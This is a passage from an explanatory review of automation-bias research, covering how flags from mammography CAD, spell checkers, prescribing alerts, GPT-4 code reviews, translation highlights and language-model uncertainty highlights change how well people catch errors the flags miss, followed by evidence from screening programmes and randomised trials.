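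In the British trial, too, the same people read everything twice, and they recorded suspicious spots on paper forms. For *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) entered 2,889 of these reports into a database, which let them check whether a reader had noticed the cancer itself. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert radiologist identified 82 separate signs of cancer on those mammograms, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

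With CAD, readers recorded the correctly marked signs 1.6 percentage points more often and the other 34 signs 4.7 points less often. Both changes were significant. Weighting each by its share of the signs gives the overall effect:

change in detection = (48/82) × 1.6 − (34/82) × 4.7 = −1.0 percentage points

That total was not significant. The trial's average hid a small gain and a larger loss, which roughly cancelled out because the software left so many of the signs unmarked. On an easier set of cancers, the same two effects could have produced a net gain.

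Many of the 45 cancers showed more than one sign, and a reader who overlooked one might still have called the woman back for another. The loss of 4.7 points on signs therefore does not mean that readers missed 4.7% more women.

The forms also rule out the earlier concern that false marks inflated the number of correct call-backs. Readers called back a woman with cancer for the wrong spot 196 times with CAD and 196 times without. But they were 12 percentage points more likely to record a healthy spot when they saw a mark on it, and 5 points more likely to call it suspicious.

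The forms can't show whether readers overlooked the unmarked signs or noticed and dismissed them.

### Which readers lose the most

The effect of marks may differ between strong and weak readers. Povyakalo and colleagues tested this with the trial's data. They scored each cancer for difficulty, which was the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and scored each reader for the ability to tell cancers from healthy cases:

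ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who calls women back at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers used these two scores to predict how likely a given reader was to call back a given woman, once with CAD and once without, and took the difference as the effect of CAD.

Cut-offs based on the predictions divided the readers and cancers into groups. Among the 44 less able readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most able readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

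Without CAD, the six readers had found the difficult cancers in 36 of 89 readings, or 40%. A drop of 14.5 points, or about 13 readings, would take them to 26%, slightly below the 29% that the other readers reached without CAD. The gain of 1.6 points is much smaller, but it covers nearly 2,000 readings and amounts to about 32 more correct call-backs.

There are good reasons to doubt the larger figure. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing where the effect was greatest, and the confidence intervals do not account for that. They also picked the six best readers by their results without CAD. Some of the six had probably been lucky in those sessions and would have done worse the next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to sensitivity. Taylor's group had found no evidence that CAD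 affected able and less able readers differently.

The 2008 analysis partly addresses the point about luck, because it scored readers on their sessions with and without CAD combined. Marks again helped weaker readers and hindered the strongest ones on signs of medium difficulty. However, the software had marked those signs correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that good readers see so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot may make them less suspicious of it.

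That would be a different problem from missing unflagged tumours. About 11 of the 15 difficult cancers had no correct mark, so the lack of marks may partly explain the loss among the best readers. But when Povyakalo and colleagues split the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group.

Experience seems to protect readers from another kind of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram as a whole. They believed the ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and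 20% correctly. These gaps include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm compared with reading alone.

### Where readers look when AI marks the image

Current AI systems usually give each mark a score as well as a location. In 2025, Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands tested one such system while a camera tracked the readers' eyes. In their study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

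| Average per radiologist | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the tumour area | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist gives a random woman with cancer a higher suspicion score than a random healthy woman. Its rise was statistically significant, as were both changes in where the radiologists looked. The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance, though the change in sensitivity was close to the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.06).

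Gommers's group counted a part of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a point where the eyes rested, which is a little more than a thumb's width at arm's length. Radiologists covered only about a ninth of the breast without AI, so they must take in a lot through peripheral vision. With AI, they covered about 14% less and spent a second longer on the tumour, but their eyes did not reach it any sooner.

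In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move on more quickly. This is the all-clear explanation again, now presented as a benefit, which it is as long as the low scores are right.

Readers may search more of an image when software marks it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that radiologists located abnormalities sooner when the software drew boxes around them, but also took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs. They may have used the time they saved to check beyond the marked spots.

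### Cancers that current AI misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when a current AI system is wrong. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it falsely marked. The other cases were 26 cancers that the AI found and 6 healthy women it correctly passed.

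On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The typical reader went from finding 10 of them to finding five or six.

Every reader worked without AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have contributed to the drop. The readers also called back fewer of the healthy women with false marks, which suggests that something did. Their median specificity on these cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the median call-back rate fell from 79% to 61%. If the marks had only drawn suspicion to the wrong places, call-backs should have gone up.

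The readers may have become stricter in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI. For instance, they may have decided that they had called back too many women in the first. Having half of them start with AI would have helped separate its effect from these other influences.

But the AI could also have made readers less willing to call a spot suspicious. It displayed every mark with a score of at least 10 out of 100, and a reader may take a very low score to mean that the spot is probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers picked out something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI.

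A test of another current system had a similar result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by a relative 7% and raised specificity by a relative 28%. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. That test also used a set with far more cancers than real screening.

The eye tracking in Taib's study suggests that readers searched slightly less with AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less and so failed to detect the tumours. However, the difference is less than one stop over a 25-second reading, while detection fell by nearly half. Many readers probably looked at or near the tumour and didn't flag it, unless the missing stops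 were the ones that would have landed on it. An average over the whole image can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### How both results can hold

The results of the two eye-tracking studies are compatible, because the AI missed a much larger share of the cancers in one of them. In the British set, it missed 14 of 40, or 35%. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who noted that the AI did better alone in the Dutch set than the radiologists did with its help. It can't have missed many cancers there, so the radiologists' narrower search probably did little harm.

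Suppose that AI raises detection of the cancers it marks by 7.5 percentage points and lowers detection of the others by 32 points. The 32-point drop comes from the British study. The 7.5 is an invented figure, chosen so that the first row of the table matches the 5.5-point rise in sensitivity in the Dutch study.

| Share of cancers that the AI marks | Change in overall detection |
|---|---|
| 95% | +5.5 points |
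| 81% | 0 |
| 65% | −6.3 points |

So the same readers with the same habits could gain in one study and lose in the other. The 32-point loss may not apply everywhere, because it comes from ten readers with little experience of AI, who always used it second, on a set in which two-thirds of the women had cancer. In actual screening, readers might lose less because they would know the software better, or more if they came to trust it after months of accurate marks.

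Average accuracy rose in the Dutch study, but the radiologists could still have done much worse on cancers the AI missed. If the AI missed 4 of the 75 cancers, the 12 radiologists would have read those four a total of 48 times. A 32-point drop in detection would then mean about 15 extra misses among 900 readings of women with cancer, and a modest gain on the other 71 cancers would offset them.

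## Experiments on text, prescriptions and program code

Mammogram readers take in much of the image through peripheral vision, but proofreaders have to go through the words more or less in order, so they look at most errors whether or not the software has flagged them. If flags do harm mainly by keeping people from looking at the rest of the material, they should do less harm in reading text than in visual search.

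But people can read an error without noticing it. A wrong dose looks like any other number until someone compares it with a reference, and a line of code may be wrong only because of what another function does. If people skip these checks because nothing is flagged, flags could do at least as much harm here as in mammography.

### Proofreading with a spelling and grammar checker

In the work behind *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?* (Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues, 2005), 33 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh proofread a one-page business letter. Half of them used Microsoft Word with its spelling and grammar checker, and the others had no software. A summary from 2003, *Beware the spelling checker*, gives the average number of errors per student and splits the students by their verbal scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test:

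| Verbal score | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

Without the checker, the students with higher scores made less than half as many errors as the others. With it, they lost nearly all of that advantage.

All the students read the same letter, so the experiment could have compared how often they missed the same unflagged errors with and without the checker's flags. The totals don't show this, because they can include errors that the checker missed, errors that it flagged but the students left alone, and mistakes that the students added. WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* reports that the checker also flagged correct phrases and that students added mistakes as a result. So some of the 11 extra errors among the stronger students came from following false flags, and we can't tell how many came from relying on the checker to catch everything.

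The totals also depend on the errors in the letter. A letter full of simple misspellings, which a checker nearly always catches, would have favoured the software. The 33 students were split into four groups, so each average is based on about eight people.

The stronger students' total rose by 11 errors and the weaker students' by about 5. The most able readers also seemed to lose the most in the British mammography trial, probably because strong reviewers find more of the unflagged errors by themselves and so have more to lose.

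### Prescriptions without a warning

Prescribing software can alert doctors when a drug or dose looks unsafe. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when such alerts are wrong. A later article, *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, describes the experiment, in which medical students used a simulated prescribing system. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check the drug reference information themselves.

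The researchers counted omission errors, in which a student missed a real prescribing error, and commission errors, in which a student withheld a safe drug because of a false alert. According to the article, correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% compared with scenarios without alerts, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

If these are relative changes, a group that made errors in 30% of scenarios without alerts (an invented figure) would make them in about 12% with correct alerts and 56% with incorrect ones. On those assumptions, the alerts would reduce errors overall if they were correct in more than about 60% of scenarios.

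The experiment therefore has a baseline without flags, which many studies lack. The 86.6% figure is good evidence that an incorrect alert system makes prescribing worse, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from missing alerts. Such a system can either miss a real error or warn about a safe drug, and the figure doesn't separate the two. In addition, comparing scenarios isolates the effect of a missing alert only if the same prescribing errors appear in both.

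Attention can explain only part of any such loss. A student who orders a drug knows which drug it is, so an alert about something else can't keep them from noticing it, but they may skip looking it up. These students had the reference information and a clear instruction to use it, but still did worse with incorrect alerts than with none.

### Code review that starts from a list of problems

Before a change goes into software, another programmer usually reads the code and comments on problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a review written by a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) helps reviewers do this. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The problems ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to bugs.

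For a third of the reviews, the developers had no automatic review. For another third, they started from one that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review listing every planted problem, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was automatic. All three sets of reviews covered the same programs.

| Average per review | No automatic review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
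|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed at the start | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as those who started from nothing. The lists that began with GPT-4's reviews were longer, but the additional problems from GPT-4 were mostly minor. Two experienced developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the additional problems averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was in a program that converts numbers to other formats, which used base 8 instead of base 16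 for hexadecimal numbers.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automatic reviews biased the developers, who then found hardly any planted problems beyond those already listed. They do not report how often developers without an automatic review found the problems that GPT-4 missed, so they don't show a loss on those problems directly. We can use the accounting formula to work out what the totals imply. Developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. If that holds for the planted problems it listed, they must have found about 22% of the others to reach 50% overall. Whether this is a loss depends on how many of the listed problems developers would have found by themselves:

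| Listed problems found without the automatic review | Implied rate for the others without it | Implied loss on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 28 points |
| 70% | 36% | 14 points |
| 89% | 22% | None |

The estimates are rough, partly because they mix averages and medians. The loss could be small if GPT-4 found the same easy problems that people find, as often happens with mammography software, or nearly 30 points if GPT-4's successes were unrelated to what people find easy. The total effect is also uncertain. After adjusting for the program and the developer's experience, starting from GPT-4's review multiplied the odds of finding a planted problem by 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.0.

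The complete reviews listed only the four planted problems, but the programs also had others. Developers who started from a complete review reported an average of 5.6 additional problems (9.6 − 4.0). Those without an automatic review found about half of the planted problems in a typical program, so about 5.7 of the problems they reported were others. A list of four correct flags therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the number of unflagged problems that developers reported. This compares only counts, so the list could still have changed which unflagged problems they found or how serious these were.

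#### Where the developers looked

According to the paper, the lines developers commented on show that those with an automatic review focused on the places it pointed to. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, developers commented on 484 different lines without an automatic review, 371 with GPT-4's and 407 with the complete one. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in all three conditions, so developers with an automatic review must have commented on the same lines as one another more often.

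Some of that overlap is automatic. If three developers start from the same nine comments and each keeps seven, their reviews will largely agree even if all three read the rest of the code as carefully as usual. The paper has no eye-movement data to show whether they did. Still, the overlap matters to a team that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first missed, because two people who start from the same list are likely to miss some of the same things.

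Developers with automatic reviews took about 15 minutes longer on average than those without them, although the difference could be due to chance. They spent some of that time checking the comments they had received. With the complete review, they spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote everything themselves. As in the letter search by Drew and colleagues, people can take just as long overall with flags and still search less outside them.

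Comments can also help reviewers find specific types of bug that they would otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues describe this result from an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without another reviewer's comments. One correct flag might therefore lead a reviewer to similar unflagged errors, which would offset some of the harm.

Some labels cover a whole block of code and indicate only its origin. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, researchers labelled blocks of code as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants and left the same blocks unlabelled for others. The label made people spend more time on the code but did not change how closely they examined it. However, this kind of label does not imply that unlabelled code is safe.

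Developers may prefer to get the flags first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented an AI review at the start with one that answered questions on demand, at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The comparison measured what they liked, which may differ from what helps them find errors.

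### Highlighted words in machine translation

Professional translators often correct a machine's translation instead of starting from scratch. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighting the words that are probably wrong helps them. In the main part of the study, 24 professionals corrected medical abstracts and social media posts that software had translated from English, half of them into Dutch and half into Italian.

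For each language, one group of three translators saw no highlights, and three other groups of three each saw a different kind. The first kind marked words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, as a best case for automated flagging. The second came from software trained on human error annotations, and the third from the translation model's own uncertainty.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors. For example, they removed the negation from a sentence saying that a study had found no significant differences. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without. But each kind of highlight covered more than 62% of the planted errors, and the uncertainty-based kind covered all of them, so the gain comes mostly, or in that one case entirely, from flagged errors. At most about five planted errors could have gone unflagged in any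 condition, too few to measure whether highlights led translators to correct fewer unflagged errors.

The study does allow a comparison of the same unflagged text with and without highlights, but for edits instead of errors. Sarti and colleagues took the places where highlights would have appeared and checked how much the translators without highlights had changed there. They report the share of highlighted characters that translators edited, and how many times higher this was than for the rest of the text. Dividing one by the other gives the share edited in the unhighlighted text:

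| Language and source of highlights | Highlighted text, highlights hidden | Highlighted text, highlights shown | Other text, highlights hidden | Other text, highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, earlier translators | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, trained software | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Italian, earlier translators | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
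| Italian, trained software | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |

The Dutch results resemble the loss found in other experiments. Translators with highlights edited the highlighted text nearly as much as those without, but they edited the rest of the text between a third and almost a half less. In the Italian results, by contrast, translators with highlights edited more everywhere, and the largest relative increase was outside the highlights.

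Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast, but chance is at least as plausible because each figure comes from only three translators. Those without highlights edited 14% of the text in Dutch and 5% in Italian, while every group with highlights edited between 9% and 16%. Perhaps the three Dutch translators without highlights were heavy editors and the three Italian ones were light editors. That can't fully explain the Dutch pattern, since heavy editors should have changed more of both kinds of text. But the combined evidence is too weak to show a general effect in either direction.

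Fewer edits may not mean more errors, because translators often change wording that was already acceptable, and highlights might reduce these unnecessary changes. When other professionals rated the corrected translations from 0 to 100, quality was similar with and without highlights in most comparisons, though translators without highlights did somewhat worse on social media posts. There was therefore no sign that highlights made the final text worse overall. However, average ratings could fail to reflect a few serious errors, just as they failed to reflect the gain on the planted errors.

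Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed, though the results for planted errors suggest otherwise. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors the software had missed. The students in the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley responded similarly to an alarm that they knew missed many failures.

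### Highlights in the output of language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Researchers have therefore built software that estimates which claims in an answer are doubtful, so that an interface can highlight them. One such system is SpanUQ (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, *SPANUQ*, 2026), which examines a language model's internal activity and gives each claim an uncertainty score.

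Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked, which it has not". They did not test this on users, so it is a prediction about how people will behave. Their measurements do show why the inference would be risky. Human judges found that 18.6% of the claims made by one language model were wrong. If an interface highlighted the most uncertain fifth of the claims, 10.5% of the rest would still be wrong. For 2,000 claims, that gives:

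| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 204 | 196 | 400 | 51% |
| Not highlighted | 168 | 1,432 | 1,600 | 10.5% |
| All | 372 | 1,628 | 2,000 | 18.6% |

The highlights would be useful, because about half of the highlighted claims would be false. But 45% of the false claims would not be highlighted, and roughly one in ten unhighlighted claims would be false. A reader who stopped checking the unhighlighted text would miss nearly half of the errors.

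The errors that SpanUQ leaves unflagged are likely to be the ones a model makes most consistently. SpanUQ learns from how often a model contradicts itself when it answers the same question 20 times, so if the model repeats a false claim every time, SpanUQ learns to treat that claim as certain.

#### Highlights that mark support

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that mark the facts an answer uses, not the parts that may be wrong. A language model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then answers it and highlights the parts of its reasoning that use those facts. The highlights are meant to help a person check the answer.

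The researchers collected 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each without highlights. They had 63 students judge 10 answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment compares the same errors with and without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
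| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students with highlights worked faster and caught 17 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This was partly because they were more willing to accept any answer, but they also seem to have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rough calculation from the averages gives a d′, which measures this ability, of 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without.

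The students' results varied a lot. If the two groups were the same size and the reported spreads measure variation between students, the 17-point loss is about 2.6 standard errors and so probably real. The gain of nearly 6 points on correct answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

If both figures are accurate, highlights increase the share of correct judgements when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, the net gain would be about 3 percentage points. That gain would disappear if accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Nguyen and colleagues similarly estimate that highlights would still help over a whole set of real questions, because models are usually right.

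This shows that highlights can reassure people about an answer even when it is wrong. It doesn't directly measure the loss on unflagged errors, because no highlight warned of an error. In an interface that highlights doubtful claims, unhighlighted text might reassure people in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues fear. But the effect may be smaller, because a highlight marking a claim as supported reassures people more directly than the lack of a warning.

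How much flags can reduce people's detection of unflagged errors also depends on how many errors people catch without flags. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong conclusions when the answer was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. When people already miss most errors without flags, flags can't lower the detection rate much further.

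### When a prompt lowers scrutiny of what it touches

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that another kind of prompt, a clarifying question that an AI assistant asks before answering, can lower scrutiny of the very things the question is about.

In one experiment, 180 participants asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each task had three parts, each with a firm requirement. Half of the participants first answered questions about their preferences on two of the parts. Each participant received three responses, two of which broke one requirement.

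In one task, for example, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. If they said yes, the assistant would recommend a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive, missing the deadline.

| Where the broken requirement was | Participants who reported it | Participants who accepted that paragraph |
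|---|---|---|
| In a part that a question had covered | 23% | 72% |
| In a part that no question had covered | 37% | 59% |
| In any part, for participants who got no questions | 38% | 57% |

The researchers rotated 18 broken requirements so that each appeared equally often in parts with and without a question, and they gave the same 18 to the group that got no questions. The difference between 23% and 37% was statistically significant, and the rotation makes it unlikely that the difference came from some problems being harder to spot. Overall, participants who got questions reported 30% of the problems and those who got none reported 38%, but that difference could be due to chance.

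On parts that no question covered, participants who got questions did about as well as those who got none. They spent less time on the whole response, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81, but this doesn't seem to have made them miss more problems in those parts.

Participants found fewer problems on the topics the questions covered. They should have found more if the questions had only drawn attention to those topics. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the assistant has understood and dealt with that part of the task. Or the response may seem to suit them, and so not need a closer look, because it follows the preference they just stated. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered a question also received a response that reflected the answer.

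Participants may have noticed some of the problems they didn't report. After the tasks, the researchers explained each broken requirement and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where participants said they had, they had still accepted the paragraph. Some may have decided that the problem didn't matter, and others may have wrongly remembered noticing it.

A clarifying question gives no warning, so a flag may not have the same effect. But a reviewer who has dealt with a flag might also feel finished with that part of the material. A translator who corrects a highlighted word may not reread the rest of the sentence, and someone approving an AI agent's plan may resolve the flagged point in a step but overlook another problem in the same step. An experiment that counts every error near a flag as flagged would not detect this effect.

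## Screening programmes and randomised trials

In most tests of mammogram readers, a third or more of the women had cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In a screening programme, about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a woman may die if her tumour is missed, and the readers may have used the software for years. Data from programmes can show how readers perform with flags under those conditions, but nobody knows at the time which women have a cancer that the reader has missed.

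### Cancers that surface later

Some missed cancers come to light when a woman notices a lump before her next screening. Researchers count these interval cancers and use them to estimate a programme's sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

A screening programme's measured sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up. Following participants for two years instead of one reveals more interval cancers, so the same programme appears less sensitive.

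Interval cancers are the closest available measure of what readers missed, but they leave out some misses and include cancers that nobody could have found. A slow-growing tumour that readers miss may cause no symptoms before the next screening, where finding it counts as a success. A fast-growing tumour may not have been visible at the last screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases.

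Even when a tumour was visible, its later diagnosis doesn't reveal why the reader missed it. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old Norwegian woman whose 2018 images showed an obvious mass that the radiologists missed. When the researchers later ran AI software on the images, it marked a different spot. The radiologists never saw that mark, so it can't have drawn their attention away from the tumour.

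In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the AI gave 120 interval cancers its highest risk score but marked the wrong place in 27 of them. Radiologists who knew each tumour's location judged that 19 of the 27 mammograms had been correctly read as normal. Another seven showed only vague signs, and one showed subtle signs that might have justified a call-back. If the original readers had seen the marks, a simple count would have attributed up to 27 missed cancers to the marks, although at most one or two could realistically have been found.

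### Older CAD in American practice

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. These are the results for those seven:

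| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were highly statistically significant, but the change in sensitivity could be due to chance. Fenton's team estimated that radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer, a ratio that no reader test reproduces.

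The last two rows of the table are roughly what we would expect if flags improved detection of the cancers they marked and worsened detection of the others. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and often appear as calcifications, which CAD marked very reliably. Invasive cancers more often appear as masses, which it marked less reliably. But neither change was statistically significant, and only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers calculated that a good test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms.

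In *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), Fenton's group analysed 1.6 million film mammograms taken at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006, according to MDedge. Specificity was again lower with CAD and sensitivity to invasive cancer was similar, as Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. Tumours were also about the same size and stage at diagnosis. According to Diagnostic Imaging, CAD may have done better in trials because radiologists in ordinary practice follow the instructions for using it less strictly. For example, some might look at the marks before finishing their own search.

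Constance Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015 with digital mammograms, using 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was significant. But among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Their odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were about half their odds without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

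That result depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read about 46,000 mammograms without CAD. At 5 cancers per 1,000, these would include about 230 cancers. The radiologists missed about 24 of them, and would have missed about 38 at the miss rate they had with CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was one of several subgroup analyses.

#### What else differed

Women in these studies were not randomly assigned to CAD, so other differences between the groups could have produced the results, a problem called confounding. For instance, readers find a larger share of cancers in women who have gone longer without a mammogram, probably because the tumours have had more time to grow. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% among women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% among those who had waited at least 28 months.

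In Lehman's data, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came about a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it, so the CAD group had more of the difficult cases. Applying the detection rates without CAD to the CAD group's mix of intervals between mammograms lowers sensitivity without CAD from 87.3% to about 86.6%, which removes about a third of the two-point gap between the groups.

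The researchers adjusted for waiting time, age and several other factors, but not for factors they had no record of. Radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Those who read mammograms both with and without CAD did so at different sites, which may have differed in other ways.

None of these studies compared detection of marked and unmarked tumours, so detection of unmarked tumours could have fallen without showing in the totals, as happened in some reader tests.

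### One reader with CAD against two without

Random assignment deals with confounding, but researchers still have to choose what to compare. The English trial CADET II tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace the usual two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that 31,057 women took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to two readers, one reader with CAD, or both arrangements. Of every 30 women, 28 got both, so most of the comparison covers the same women.

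Two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers in this group, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader called back slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The 227 cancers are those that at least one arrangement found, so they don't include any that both missed.

The trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so we can't measure directly what CAD added. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, which would be about 12 among the 28,204 women in this trial. A single reader without CAD might then have found about 187 cancers, and CAD would have added about 11, after subtracting any that the reader missed because CAD left them unmarked.

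The two arrangements found almost equal numbers, but not the same cancers. Both found 170, two readers alone found 29, and one reader with CAD found another 28. The researchers later went back to the mammograms to see what kinds of cancer each arrangement was better at finding:

| Main sign of cancer | Share of cancers | Share that CAD marked | Which arrangement found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66% | 87% | No difference |
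| Calcifications | 25% | 100% | No difference |
| Distorted tissue | 6% | 50% | Two readers |
| Asymmetry between the breasts | 3% | 80% | One reader with CAD |

CAD and the reader who used it both did worst on distorted tissue. The reader may have been reassured when CAD marked nothing. But a single reader without CAD might have missed the same cancers, in which case double reading did better because it had a second reader. Only about 14 cancers were of this type.

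### The Swedish trial of AI

The largest randomised trial of current software is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

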